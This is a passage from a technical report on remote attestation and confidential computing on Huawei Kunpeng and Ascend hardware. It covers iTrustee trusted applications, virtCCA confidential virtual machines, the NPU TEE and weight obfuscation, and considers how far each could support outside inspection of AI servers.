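3. The quoting library, also in the normal world, calls the quoting trusted application (QTA) in the secure world. The QTA has privileges that other TAs lack.
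4. The QTA requests a report from tcmgr, a service inside iTrustee. iTrustee measures the target TA in memory, without the TA taking part.
5. The signed report travels back through the QTA, the quoting library and the RA Service to the RA Client.
6. The RA Client checks the signature and certificates and compares the measurements with reference values.

Huawei's pages differ on which component signs the report. The white paper names the QTA, while the feature guide names tcmgr. Huawei publishes the QTA's source code, and customers with a suitable Huawei certificate can compile their own copy, so if the QTA did the signing, a customer might be able to alter it to sign false measurements. In the programming interface in Huawei's *API Overview*, the QTA obtains a report by calling iTrustee, which suggests that tcmgr signs, but an inspectorate would want this confirmed.

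Starting with version 1.4.0 of the secure operating system, programs in containers (isolated groups of processes on one Linux system) can also request reports. Their copy of the QTA can fetch reports but cannot create attestation keys.

Huawei keeps the detailed message format in a developer guide that customers have to request. Its public instructions and the open-source verifier point to at least these contents:

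| Content | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|
| UUID | Which TA iTrustee measured |
| Nonce | Whether the report is a response to this request |
| Image hash | Whether the TA's program file matches the approved version |
| Memory hash | Whether the TA's code and fixed data in memory match the approved version |
| Signature and AK certificate | Whether the report came from a recognised iTrustee system |

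According to Huawei's *Feature Usage*, the SDK calculates both reference hashes when a developer builds a TA, and the verifier can choose to compare one or both. The memory hash is more useful because iTrustee computes it from what is in memory when the request arrives, so it would change if someone modified the TA's code after loading it. But it covers only code and read-only data, so a TA that takes its settings from Linux could behave quite differently on two servers and have the same hashes on both.

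It is less clear whether a report identifies the version of iTrustee that produced it. openEuler's *Remote Attestation (Kunpeng Security Library)* describes an input file with a true-or-false field called "TCB", which usually stands for trusted computing base, the hardware and software that a system's security depends on. The field may control whether a report includes measurements of iTrustee, but the guide does not explain it and sets it to false in its example. Without such measurements, a verifier could not tell from the report whether the server had reverted to an old version of iTrustee with a known flaw.

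A missing report is also hard to interpret. In Huawei's test procedure *Remote Attestation of TAs*, which has the same title as the white-paper page, the tester stops the TA and requests another report, and the request is expected to fail. An owner can therefore end the reporting by stopping the TA, and from outside this would look much like a crash.

### Certifying the key, with or without anonymity

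KunpengSecL, Huawei's open-source attestation project, supports three ways of certifying the AK. The default relies on the AIK and Huawei's certificate, and uses no extra server. If each processor has its own AIK, which Huawei implies but does not state, the verifier can tell when two reports come from the same machine.

The second option adds an Attestation Service, a server that certifies AKs. The QTA sends it the public AK and the QTA's own measurement, with a signature based on the device's certificate. If the service accepts these, it returns a certificate, which the Kunpeng server stores and reuses. This option suits outside inspection better because the service can refuse an altered QTA, and the inspectorate could run the service itself. In the openEuler guide, the service's operator provides a signing key and a Huawei certificate file, presumably for recognising genuine devices. Huawei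 would still endorse the hardware, but the inspectorate would decide which AKs to accept.

The third option, Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), hides which machine signed. The service gives each approved machine a credential, and a machine can prove that it has one without revealing which. In a common version, the service holds two secret numbers, x and y, and the machine holds a secret f. The credential consists of three points on an elliptic curve (points that can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers):

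A, B = yA, and C = x(A + fB).

Before each use, the machine multiplies all three points by a new random number r. The results satisfy the same equations, since rB = y(rA) and rC = x(rA + f·rB), so the credential is still valid. Without r or f, nobody can practically tell that the old and new points belong to the same machine. The machine also proves that it knows f without disclosing it. Huawei does not publish its formulas on these pages, but the sample settings for KunpengSecL contain two secret group keys labelled X and Y, which fits this version. The sample values are public, so anyone could issue valid credentials if an operator failed to replace them. The openEuler guide warns operators to change them.

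Anonymity makes sense for cloud customers who do not want their machines tracked, but it would prevent an inspector from counting machines. The inspector could not distinguish one server answering a hundred requests from a hundred servers answering one each. In some DAA schemes, a machine always shows the same pseudonym to the same verifier, which would allow counting without serial numbers. Huawei does not mention this option in its interface description.

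### What outsiders can run and inspect

KunpengSecL launched in 2022 and later added support for TAs. openEuler distributes the verifier, the RA Service and the Attestation Service as packages. A test mode uses fixed nonces and stored reports, so an outsider can try some of the verification software without a Kunpeng server. Huawei has also published the source code of the quoting library, the QTA, the SDK and the Linux driver.

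iTrustee itself is absent from the components that Huawei lists as open source, and so is the server's firmware. iTrustee measures the TA and generates the AK, so an outsider can inspect nearly everything that carries or checks a report but not the code that determines what is in it. Copying iTrustee out of the server's storage might not help either. Huawei lists decrypting iTrustee among the BIOS's functions, which implies that the stored copy is encrypted.

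Huawei still maintains the TrustZone Kit. The kit's change log, *What's New*, has entries up to June 2026, when Huawei increased the number of sessions that iTrustee supports and revised the instructions for building the certificate import tool. It is less certain whether the KunpengSecL library is still maintained. openEuler included it in the documentation for its 25.03 release in March 2025, but Huawei's change log covers the kit and is not evidence of recent work on the library.

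One unfinished part of KunpengSecL would be directly relevant to Ascend. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the developers planned at launch for it to report the status of devices connected by PCIe, the usual connection for plug-in cards, but the design was at an early stage. The openEuler guide now lists a command for querying a device's status. It does not explain what measures the device or which devices the command covers, so the command may be little more than a placeholder.

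### Could a trusted application sign statements for an inspector?

Suppose an inspectorate and a laboratory write a small TA that signs statements about a server, such as how many Ascend cards it has and how busy they are. Both parties compile the agreed source code and check that they get the same hashes. The laboratory then loads the TA, and the inspectorate requests attestation reports to confirm that the TA is running unmodified.

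The TA would need a signing key, which it could generate and store with iTrustee's sealing function. This function encrypts data so that only the same TA, with the same measurement, can decrypt it. Linux could hold the encrypted file, but neither Linux nor an altered version of the TA could extract the key.

The inspectorate must also confirm that the public key it receives came from the TA. This is difficult because Huawei's public interface description mentions no field in the report where a TA can put its own key. Using a hash of the key as the nonce would not prove the key's origin, because whoever requests the report supplies the nonce. The laboratory could generate a key on Linux, request a report on the genuine TA with that key's hash as the nonce, and present the key as the TA's. Huawei's restricted developer guide may contain a solution, and Huawei could presumably add a suitable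 field. The inspectorate might also be able to use the encryption of TA program files, which Huawei introduced in June 2024. If only the secure world can decrypt such a file, the inspectorate could include a secret in it, and the TA could use that secret to authenticate its key.

Even with a properly authenticated key, the TA would have little to report on. It can access its own memory and stored data, the services that iTrustee offers, and whatever the client application passes in. Through iTrustee it may also be able to use devices assigned to the secure world. It could reliably count the signatures it had made since it started, but dating them is harder. On phones, iTrustee provides a clock that never runs backwards but resets when iTrustee restarts, so the inspectorate would do better to send a nonce with each request and record the time itself.

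The TA cannot access the Ascend card, because the card's driver runs in Linux. The client application would have to tell the TA how busy the card is, and would send that figure as an ordinary number. If the laboratory altered the client to send 5 percent instead of 95, the TA would sign 5 percent, and the attestation report would still correctly show that the TA was unmodified.

iTrustee could access the card directly if the card were assigned to the secure world. TrustZone permits this for hardware devices in general, but iTrustee would need an Ascend driver, and the published list of TrustZone Kit components does not include one. The AI software that normally uses the card is also written for a full Linux system, which iTrustee is not. Huawei's virtCCA, which protects whole virtual machines, is better suited to that software.

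Huawei could instead have iTrustee check the Linux kernel and the Ascend driver from the secure world. This is plausible because the phone version already supports integrity checks on the Android kernel. An ordinary TA can read only the memory that a client shares with it, so Huawei would have to build the check into iTrustee or give a TA special privileges. The inspectorate would then have more reason to believe that the driver had passed on the card's figures unchanged, though an owner might modify the driver between checks. The figures would still come from the card's firmware. The card would have to sign its own readings to provide evidence that did not depend on Linux. The TA could then check the signatures or forward the readings to the inspectorate.

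## How does Kunpeng protect and attest a whole virtual machine?

For AI software and other programs that need a full Linux system, Huawei offers confidential virtual machines (cVMs). Each runs its own Linux and ordinary applications in memory that the server's administrator and hypervisor cannot read. A cVM can also supply a signed report, called a token, on how it started. Huawei has two kits for running cVMs. The TEE Kit, for a new model of the Kunpeng 920, imitates Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). The CCA Kit, for the Kunpeng 950, uses CCA itself.

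### What Arm CCA adds to TrustZone

Arm introduced CCA with Armv9-A, a recent version of its processor architecture. CCA adds a Realm world and a Root world to TrustZone's normal and secure worlds, as openEuler's *Introduction to Arm CCA* explains. The Realm world holds the cVMs, which Arm calls realms. The Root world holds the most privileged firmware, which handles secure boot and switches the processor between the other worlds. Trusted applications stay in the secure world, and the hypervisor and ordinary virtual machines stay in the normal world.

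Under CCA, the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines run and how much memory each one gets, as cloud operators want. A hypervisor that controls memory can normally read it too, so CCA places a small program, the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), between the hypervisor and the realms. The hypervisor sends the RMM requests, for example to create a realm or give a realm another page of memory, and the RMM rejects any that would break the isolation between realms.

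Firmware in the Root world keeps a table that assigns each page of physical memory to a world, and the processor enforces these assignments by checking the table when software accesses memory. The hypervisor can no longer read a page once it has handed that page to a realm.

### How virtCCA imitates CCA in the secure world

In *virtCCA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out to provide the same service on servers without CCA. Half of the ten authors worked at Huawei, though the lead author, Xiangyi Xu, is not its chairman. They expected CCA chips to take several years to reach cloud companies and existing Arm servers to stay in use long after that. Those servers also could not use the operating-system and hypervisor code that developers had already written for CCA.

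The method depends on Arm's privilege levels, called exception levels. Applications run at EL0, operating systems at EL1, hypervisors at EL2, and the firmware that switches between the normal and secure worlds at EL3. TrustZone's secure world originally had no EL2, so it could run a small operating system and its applications but had no hardware support for virtual machines. Arm added this level, called Secure EL2, in version 8.4 of its architecture.

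virtCCA puts its own monitor there, the TrustZone Management Monitor (TMM), which does the job of CCA's RMM. The cVMs run below it in the secure world, and the hypervisor stays outside. The TMM has about 4,000 lines of code. Xu and colleagues consider this short enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, but they report no such proof.

A cVM starts as follows:

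1. When the server powers on, its firmware reserves one continuous block of memory for cVMs and sets a hardware filter so that the normal world cannot access it. The administrator chooses the size of the block in the BIOS.
2. The user sends the host a kernel, a temporary file system, the configuration and a device tree, which is a description of the cVM's virtual hardware.
3. The hypervisor asks the TMM to create the cVM. The TMM takes memory from the reserved block, copies the starting code and data into it, and measures them.
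4. The hypervisor activates the cVM, which fixes the initial measurement until the cVM is destroyed.
5. The TMM loads the state of a virtual processor and enters the guest, the operating system inside the cVM.

The block must be continuous because the hardware filter can distinguish only eight regions of memory. Hypervisors usually scatter a virtual machine's pages across memory, which would quickly use up all eight regions. An earlier system, Twinvisor, dealt with this by repeatedly moving and compacting memory while the server ran. virtCCA avoids that work, but ordinary programs cannot use the reserved memory even when no cVM needs it.

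The filter separates the cVMs from the host but not from one another. For that, the TMM uses two stages of address translation. When a program in a cVM uses the address v, the guest's own page tables translate it to g(v), which the guest takes for a physical address. The TMM's tables then translate this to the true physical address,

p = t(g(v)).

A malicious guest can write anything into g but cannot change t, which leads only to memory that the TMM has assigned to that cVM.

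A cVM still needs the hypervisor for devices and scheduling. When a network packet arrives or the guest uses a virtual disk, the processor leaves the cVM and enters the TMM. The TMM saves the guest's registers in its own memory, clears sensitive values, and passes the hypervisor only the information needed to handle the event. The hypervisor handles the event and then calls the TMM to resume the cVM. The TMM also relabels interrupts when the processor leaves the cVM, because the hardware signals them differently in the secure world from the way Linux is designed to handle them. The guest's interrupt driver therefore doesn't need to be changed.

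The host still carries the cVM's network and disk traffic, so the guest has to encrypt anything secret, and the host can stop the cVM at any moment. Xu and colleagues do not try to defend against denial of service, side channels or false interrupts, and they assume that the attacker cannot physically reach the machine. An inspectorate could not assume this about an owner that keeps the server in its own building.

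### A version for processors without Secure EL2

Xu and colleagues also built a version of virtCCA for older processors, where the secure world has no second stage of address translation. In this version, the TMM runs at EL3, alongside the firmware that switches between worlds. It makes each guest's page tables read-only, so any attempt to change them goes to the TMM. The TMM then checks that the requested memory belongs to that cVM. The design also removes the instructions for switching to another set of page tables from the guest, so that it can't avoid this check.

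Older chips also lack hardware for delivering virtual interrupts in the secure world, so the TMM emulates it in software, and the guest has to replace its normal device accesses with explicit calls to the TMM. The guest kernel needs about 2,100 added lines of code, compared with 1,300 with Secure EL2.

This version requires more trust because a flaw in the TMM would give an attacker the processor's highest privilege level, and isolation depends on every guest kernel lacking the forbidden instructions. Someone would have to check any kernel from an untrusted customer for those instructions.

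### What the performance tests found

Xu and colleagues tested the Secure EL2 version on an early Armv8.4 server with 64 cores and 64 GB of memory, and the EL3 version on a Kunpeng 920 with 256 GB. That Kunpeng 920 had no Secure EL2, so an inspector cannot determine from the model number alone which security hardware a server has. They gave each cVM two virtual processors and 512 MB of memory and compared it with an ordinary virtual machine on the same server.

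Leaving a cVM takes time because the processor has to switch between the secure and normal worlds. With Secure EL2, a signal from one virtual processor to another took 3.42 microseconds instead of 1.93, and a simple request to a virtual network device took 21.34 instead of 18.72. In the EL3 version, the signal took 7.26 microseconds instead of 2.65, and the request took 39.29 instead of 22.08. Programs that only calculate rarely leave the cVM, so they slow down less. On a set of processor and memory tests, the average slowdown was 1.8 percent with Secure EL2 and 0.8 percent without it.

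The results for whole applications are hard to use, because the percentages in the paper's text do not match its raw figures. The text puts the overhead for the Apache web server at 29.7 percent with Secure EL2, while the raw figures give 15 percent. For Memcached, a program that keeps data in memory for fast access, the text reports a 33.8 percent overhead in the EL3 version, but the raw figures show it running 68 percent faster than in an ordinary virtual machine. The raw figures give these changes:

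| Workload | With Secure EL2 | EL3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Apache (web server), requests per second | −15% | +26% |
| Memcached, operations per second | −14% | +68% |
| Redis (in-memory database), requests per second | −1% | +15% |
| MongoDB (database), operations per second | +17% | −24% |
| Hackbench (scheduler test), time taken | +4% | +17% |

A cVM can be faster in the EL3 version because it uses the processor and memory directly, without the usual virtualisation layer. Even so, a 68 percent gain is surprising, and so is MongoDB running faster in a cVM with Secure EL2 but much slower in one without it. The results suggest that protection slows pure calculation only slightly, but its effect on programs that use networks and disks heavily is uncertain. The experiments included no AI workload or accelerator, so they do not show how much a cVM would slow a server that feeds data to Ascend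 cards.

### What the token contains

A token has two parts, one about the platform (the processor and its firmware) and one about the cVM. According to Huawei, the platform part holds the HSM's measurements of the TEE firmware, and the cVM part holds the TMM's measurements of the guest kernel and its start-up parameters.

Two keys sign it. The initial attestation key (IAK) belongs to the platform, and the manufacturer installs it with a certificate when the chip is made. The realm attestation key (RAK) belongs to the TMM, and the platform creates it during start-up, before the TMM runs. If K is the public half of the RAK, n is a challenge, and mₚ and m꜀ are the measurements of the platform and the cVM, the two parts are, in outline,

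P = Sign_IAK(H(K), mₚ) and V = Sign_RAK(K, n, m꜀).

The hash H(K) in P links the platform part to the cVM part. If someone combined the platform part from an approved server with the cVM part from another server, the hash of K would not match the one in P.

Arm's *token_parse.h* (2023), a source file in the virtCCA toolkit, lists the fields that the verification software reads. Frost, Fossati and Mandyam (2026), in *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token*, define most of the platform fields for Arm's own format, which Huawei says its reports follow. The main fields are:

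| Part | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| cVM | Challenge | A nonce or other value supplied with the request |
| cVM | Personalisation value | A value set at creation, for telling apart cVMs with the same initial measurement |
| cVM | Initial measurement | A hash of the guest's starting contents and configuration |
| cVM | Extensible measurements | Four registers to which the guest can add hashes while it runs |
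| cVM | Public key | The public half of the RAK |
| Platform | Challenge | The hash of that public key |
| Platform | Instance ID | A unique identifier for the platform's attestation key |
| Platform | Implementation ID | The platform's design, as distinct from the individual unit |
| Platform | Lifecycle | Whether the platform is in secured use, in a debugging state or retired |
| Platform | Configuration | Hardware options, such as the level of memory protection |
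| Platform | Software components | A measurement of each piece of firmware, with its version and signer |

A verifier should check the lifecycle field and accept only the secured state. A processor in a debugging state can run approved firmware, and so report the correct hashes, while an engineer reads or changes its memory from outside.

No field in the token gives a location or describes a workload. The guest could add this information through the extensible measurements, but the token would then prove only that the guest had recorded it.

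### How a customer checks the token

The customer needs to know the expected initial measurement in advance. Huawei's *Deploying the Remote Attestation SDK* provides a tool that calculates it from the guest's firmware, the device tree, the number of virtual processors and a few other settings. Every input has to match the cVM's actual configuration. For example, a recent openEuler release widened a cVM's physical addresses from 40 bits to 43, and a customer who still entered 40 would reject a genuine cVM. The documented way to get the device tree is to start the cVM once on the host, so a cautious verifier would examine the resulting file before approving its hash.

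Huawei describes the check at start-up:

1. The cVM starts a small server program from its temporary file system, and this program gets a token from the TMM.
2. The customer connects and receives a certificate that contains both parts of the token.
3. The customer's software sends the hash of the IAK's public key to a remote attestation server, which returns the IAK's certificate chain and reference values for the platform.
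4. The software checks the certificates and both signatures, and compares the initial measurement and the platform measurements with their expected values.
5. If everything matches, the two sides open an encrypted channel. The customer can then send the key for the main disk, and the cVM finishes starting.

The program requests the token in step 1, before the customer connects, so the token cannot contain a nonce from the customer. Such protocols usually put a hash of the connection's public key in the challenge field instead, and completing the connection shows that the cVM still holds the matching private key. Xu and colleagues describe a simpler exchange in which the verifier sends a challenge and the cVM returns it in a new token. This simpler exchange would suit an inspectorate that wanted periodic reports.

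A customer who already has the root certificate and checks the certificate chain themselves doesn't need to trust the attestation server for the certificates. But the customer relies on Huawei for the platform's reference values. Huawei's *Using a Remote Attestation Demo* shows a sample of the file that Huawei includes with each BIOS package. The sample lists the hash and version of six firmware components but doesn't explain what they do.

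A token that passes all these checks shows that a known guest started on a processor whose key Huawei endorses, with firmware that Huawei recognises. If a laboratory and an inspectorate agree on a guest image, both can calculate its initial measurement, and the inspectorate can later confirm from abroad that a server started that guest and no other.

iTrustee's public interface leaves open how to prove which program owns a signing key. The cVM also solves this problem, because the guest itself requests the token from the TMM. A reporting program inside the cVM could create a key pair and use the hash of the public key as the challenge. The inspectorate would then know that the key came from within that cVM. The inspectorate would also have to be sure that the laboratory could run nothing else there, since any other program with access to the TMM's service could put its own key into a token.

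An attacker who exploits a flaw in the TMM while it is running could forge an acceptable report. The platform part would still contain the TMM's approved hash, and the attacker could use the RAK to sign any guest measurement they chose. Xu and colleagues claim that compromising the TMM would not let an attacker forge such a report, because the TMM has no access to the IAK. This is right if the attacker replaces the TMM before start-up, since its hash in the platform part would change.

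### What happens after the guest has started

Attestation makes the *initial* status of the software in a cVM trustworthy, according to Huawei's *Security Features of the Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing TEE Kit*. Suppose an approved guest lets the laboratory log in, and the laboratory starts an unapproved program after the inspectorate has collected a token. A new token collected while that program is running would have the same initial measurement as the first.

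The extensible measurements are meant to fill this gap. The guest can hash a program before running it and ask the TMM to add the hash to one of the four registers, which the guest cannot later reset. Linux can automate the hashing through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), and the patches in openEuler's *rats-tls* include a check of IMA's file hashes. But the guest has to be set up to record these hashes, and the verifier has to request a new token to see them. Because IMA measures files, it could also miss commands typed into a running program or instructions that arrive over the network.

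Even the kernel may be missing from the initial measurement. In the start-up procedure above, the user supplies a kernel directly and the TMM measures it. A cVM can also start like an ordinary computer, with UEFI firmware that loads a kernel from a disk image. In that case, Huawei's tool takes the UEFI firmware as input, and its demo checks the parts of the disk image against a separate list of hashes and can print an event log of the start-up. A verifier that compared only the initial measurement would apparently accept any kernel that the approved UEFI firmware would load.

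Containers make it even harder to identify a workload from a cVM's initial measurement. Huawei says the TEE Kit supports confidential containers, which package an application to run inside a cVM, and that it draws on the open-source Kata and Confidential Containers projects for this. Usually, a small standard guest starts first and then fetches the container image, so two cVMs could have the same initial measurement even if one runs a chatbot and the other a training program. The guest can check the container's signature, but the verifier needs to know whose signatures the guest accepts. Ideally, the guest would also add the container's hash to an extensible measurement.

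The best guest virtual machine for an inspector would have no logins, a fixed disk image, and a kernel that runs only programs on an agreed list. These restrictions would be inconvenient for a laboratory that changes its code every day, so it might accept them more readily for a small reporting program than for its research.

A reporting program could use the TEE Kit's sealing key to encrypt its signing key and records on disk. Each cVM can generate a sealing key that is bound to it and stays the same after a restart, so an inspectorate could receive reports under the same signing key for months. However, the owner could still replace the records with older ones. If the program had counted 900 hours of use, the owner could restore an old copy of the disk with a count of 400, and the sealing key would still decrypt it. To detect this, the inspectorate would have to keep a record of the last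 count it received, or the server would need a counter that the owner could not turn back.

The TEE Kit can also move a running cVM from one server to another. A token collected before the move describes the old server's processor and firmware, so the verifier needs a new one afterwards. Huawei offers migration only for cVMs without device passthrough, so it is unavailable to a cVM that uses an accelerator card directly.

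### What changes on the Kunpeng 950

On the Kunpeng 950, cVMs run in a true Realm world instead of sharing TrustZone's secure world. The attestation procedure hardly changes. According to Huawei, the RMM creates and measures the cVM in place of the TMM, and the guest requests its report through CCA's own interface.

Huawei supplies the RMM and its updates, and installs the RMM in the server before sale. The management controller handles upgrades, and the BIOS decrypts the RMM at start-up. Huawei lists the kit's kernels and virtualisation software as open source but lists the RMM separately, as one of its own deliverables. Arm publishes a reference RMM that anyone can read, and Huawei may have started from it. But unless Huawei shows how its version differs from Arm's, an inspectorate would again have a hash of code that it could not examine.

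Memory encryption matters because an owner can attach equipment to a server's memory. The TEE Kit encrypts cVM memory with a key derived from the hardware, to prevent what Huawei calls near-end attacks, presumably attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. Huawei's feature list for the CCA Kit does not include memory encryption, but the Kunpeng 950 probably still encrypts cVM memory, because all systems with Arm's realm hardware will need to encrypt each world's memory separately, according to Frost and colleagues.

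The strength of the protection can still vary. Encryption alone stops an owner from reading memory, but the owner could copy an encrypted block and restore it later, returning part of the cVM to an earlier state. Arm's format has separate levels for encryption, added integrity checks, and protection against such replays. The token's configuration field should show the level, but each manufacturer chooses its own encoding, so a verifier needs Huawei's explanation of the encoding to read it.

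The CCA Kit's list also omits sealing keys, full-disk encryption and live migration, though it includes device passthrough and confidential containers. A reporting program that protected its signing key with a TEE Kit sealing key might therefore need another way to protect it on the newer processor. When openEuler wrote its introduction, its own CCA support was still limited to creating and deleting cVMs and obtaining their attestation reports.

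Most other software should carry over. Xu and colleagues kept 37 of virtCCA's 41 interface functions compatible with CCA, and the other four handle the reserved memory, which CCA does not need. Huawei also says that the current reports are consistent with those of next-generation CCA. A verifier will still need new reference values, and perhaps new certificates. The token's outer wrapper may change too. The virtCCA toolkit reads the wrapper from version 1.0 of Arm's RMM specification, while the 2026 draft by Frost and colleagues uses a different wrapper and a new profile name. The two parts inside the wrapper keep their old numbers. An inspectorate that wrote its own verification software would be wise to make it accept both formats.

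## What protection does the Ascend chip provide by itself?

A confidential virtual machine protects a program on the Kunpeng processor, but most of an AI model's calculation happens on the Ascend card, which has its own memory. An administrator who cannot read the virtual machine could still read the model's weights (the numbers set during training) once they reach the card. Huawei therefore describes a separate trusted execution environment on the chip, the NPU TEE, and a method of scrambling weights.

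Huawei has published only a few pages on these two features, but its researchers have written much more about a prototype. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, and *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor. The four researchers did the work at Huawei's research centre in Zurich, and one of them belonged to the university ETH Zurich. The prototype is not a product, and neither Huawei nor the researchers state that the NPU TEE is based on it.

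### Keeping the host out of the NPU's memory

On an ordinary Ascend server, the driver on the host allocates the card's memory and copies data into and out of it. Whoever controls the host can therefore read the weights and the users' data. The NPU TEE is meant to prevent this. In its 2025 white paper, Huawei draws the trust boundary around the NPU, so the host's operating system, the Ascend driver, the AI runtime software and the peripheral interfaces are untrusted.

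A "TEE extension component" provides the isolation by connecting the NPU to a trusted bus and closing the NPU's private memory to the host. For each task, this memory holds the user's inputs, the weights and the intermediate results. It also holds the workspace of the model's operators, such as matrix multiplication, and the KV cache, where a language model stores results for earlier words so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. According to Huawei, even an administrator on the host cannot read any of this.

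Huawei does not say whether the extension component is a circuit, firmware or both. The difference matters for chips already in data centres, because Huawei could send their owners new firmware but not a new circuit.

When a user's task ends, the NPU clears its memory before switching to another user. Otherwise the next user might recover parts of the previous user's prompts from the KV cache. Because of this clearing, an inspector who arrived after a job had finished would find no trace of it in the card's private memory, so any record of the job would have to come from somewhere else.

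Huawei says customers do not have to change their models and can keep using PyTorch, the usual software for building models, and vLLM, which serves language models to many users at once. According to the white paper's summary, the protection covers training, fine-tuning and inference (running a finished model), but the detailed description covers only inference.

The description also leaves out how data gets into the private memory. If the host is untrusted, the user has to encrypt the data before it passes through the host, and the NPU needs the key. Huawei describes no key exchange between a user and the NPU. Huawei can pair the NPU TEE with a confidential virtual machine on the Kunpeng host, and that virtual machine would receive the data first. In the Zurich prototype, the NPU instead establishes keys directly with remote users.

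### What the NPU measures and reports

The NPU TEE uses the chip's hardware root of trust to measure the software on the NPU and attest it remotely. Huawei states that the chip generates a measurement report containing the NPU's identity and security status, but does not define either item. The identity could be a serial number, which anyone could copy, or a certificate for a key that only this chip holds. The security status could be a hash for each piece of firmware, or a single value showing that the chip passed its own checks. An inspectorate could compare the hashes with those of approved firmware, but would have to trust the single value.

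According to Huawei, a related function called application measurement continuously checks key files, access-control policies and the NPU's running status after start-up, to prevent unauthorised changes to important NPU software. An accelerator has files to measure because it runs its own small operating system. On the older Ascend 910A, a control processor boots a minimal version of Linux, as Dhar and colleagues explain.

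Start-up measurements stay the same whatever the owner runs later, and continuous measurement would help with this weakness. But the files Huawei refers to are probably its own system software. Huawei does not claim that the chip measures the models or operators that customers load, and it doesn't define "running status", which could mean anything from a debugging setting to a temperature reading.

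Huawei also lists mandatory access control for cluster management as a feature of the "next-generation Ascend platform", which sets rules that the management programs cannot relax for themselves. These programs may open only the files and other objects on a fixed list, and their network ports may carry only traffic between the management programs and outside systems. Huawei intends these rules to stop malicious software from reading models and data, and to stop internal processes from leaking information through the management ports. The platform also blocks customers' own operators from driver functions that they could use to disrupt the NPU or leak data.

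The next generation presumably means the Ascend 950 series, since Huawei published the white paper in September 2025, before those chips were in use. A future reporting function would probably need to be on these lists, because it would have to read the chip's state and send the result out through a port. Huawei does not confirm that application measurement also covers the new lists. If it does, an inspectorate might be able to detect that an owner had removed the reporting function from them. Huawei describes the NPU TEE and application measurement in the present tense, but names no chip that has them.

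### Can a customer ask for the report?

Huawei publishes an attestation demo for Kunpeng's confidential virtual machines, and Kunpeng documentation includes sample firmware hashes. A limited search in Chinese found nothing equivalent for the NPU. The search did not cover English manuals or the full references for npu-smi and DCMI, a programming interface for managing Ascend cards. If Huawei has documented a command for requesting the report, it may well be in one of those references.

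| What a verifier needs | Confidential virtual machine on Kunpeng | Ascend NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the hardware | A field with a unique identifier for the platform's key | "NPU identity", in an unstated form |
| State of the firmware | A hash, version and signer for each component | "Security status", with unstated contents |
| Proof that the report is new | A challenge field | Not described in the white paper |
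| A way to request the report | Public software kit and demo | Not found in a limited search |
| Approved hashes | Sample file in the public manual | Not found in a limited search |

Huawei's own example of the NPU TEE in use, the AI assistant Celia, does not fill these gaps. When a Huawei device cannot handle a Celia request itself, it sends encrypted data to a cloud server, where the model runs inside the NPU's confidential domain. Huawei says the server must first pass a TPM-based remote attestation. TPM evidence normally covers only the host, and Huawei doesn't mention the NPU's own measurement report in this example. The exchange may include that report, or Celia may rely on the host's evidence alone.

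An inspectorate should therefore treat the NPU measurement report as something Huawei says its chips can produce, and could not plan to collect one without Huawei's help. Even a customer who buys the hardware cannot assume it includes this function, because the white paper's legal notice says that some of the features described may not be part of the purchase.

### Obfuscated weights tied to one NPU

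Huawei offers a second kind of protection, Privacy and Model Confidential Computing (PMCC). It scrambles a model's weights, inputs and outputs, and the NPU calculates with the scrambled numbers. An attacker who gains full control of the host should find only scrambled values in the host's memory, in the NPU's memory and on the connections between them.

Some arithmetic gives the right answer on scrambled numbers if both sides are scrambled in the same way. Suppose a model multiplies the weights (2, 5, 7) by the inputs (1, 3, 4) and adds the results:

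2×1 + 5×3 + 7×4 = 45.

Now shuffle both lists in the same way, to (7, 2, 5) and (4, 1, 3). The sum is the same:

7×4 + 2×1 + 5×3 = 45.

The same trick works for a whole layer of a neural network. If W is the table of weights, x the input and Π a shuffle, the model owner stores W′ = WΠ⁻¹ and the user sends x′ = Πx. The chip computes

W′x′ = WΠ⁻¹Πx = Wx,

which is the correct result, although it has received neither W nor x in the original order. A second shuffle can hide the order of the result as well.

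Huawei does not publish PMCC's actual method, which may be more complex, but it does describe three parts. Secret values called obfuscation factors determine how the model is scrambled. Huawei inserts small extra operators into the model to apply these factors inside the NPU's confidential environment. The factors are also bound to a particular NPU, so a card without matching factors could not turn copied model files back into a form that runs.

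Customers can choose where requests are scrambled. In client mode, the user's device scrambles the request and unscrambles the answer, so the server never has the plain text. In server mode, the server does both, which requires fewer changes to existing client software but exposes the request on the server. The weights stay obfuscated in either mode.

Huawei says PMCC reduces performance by less than 1 percent when it protects only the inference data, and by around 5 percent when it protects the weights, with or without the data. Huawei does not say which chip or model it tested, and it gives no evidence for its claim that attackers cannot recover the original weights. Shuffling alone would be weak protection for a fine-tuned public model, because the fine-tuned weights would still resemble the public ones and an attacker might work out the shuffle by matching the two sets.

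Huawei (2025) has also published Python code for obfuscating models. It is probably related to PMCC, since both use obfuscation factors and have separate modes for protecting the model and the data. The code keeps mapping tables that match the model's vocabulary and internal layers in length, and tables for reversing them, which suggests that the method includes shuffling. It also uses a coefficient of at most 1, presumably to scale the weights.

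This code prepares the weights on the host's CPU before anyone runs the model. If a user selects an NPU, the code logs a warning that the NPU is not yet supported and switches to the CPU. The user can supply the secret seed for the scrambling as plain text or in an encrypted file. That is reasonable if the model's owner prepares the weights on a trusted machine, but this step alone does not show the binding to one NPU promised in the white paper.

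PMCC binds only the obfuscated copy of a model to a chip. This restrains thieves and customers, but a laboratory that trained the model still has the original weights and can run them on any card. PMCC therefore can't hold a model's owner to an agreement that allows certain models only on certain hardware. Huawei also mentions measurement and audit records of the obfuscation process. These might be useful to an inspector if they identified the model and the NPU, but Huawei publishes no format for them.

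A simpler form of protection appeared in software for Ascend, apparently in July 2026. *vllm-ascend H2D加解密特性*, by the developer LLg, describes a change that encrypts words and model weights on the host and decrypts them on the NPU. This stops someone from reading the data on the connection between the two. LLg reports that it reduces speed by no more than 5 percent. The host still has the unencrypted data before it is sent, and the description includes nothing to stop the host from reading the NPU's memory afterwards. The change also doesn't attest the NPU.

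### How GuardAIn gives each party its own key

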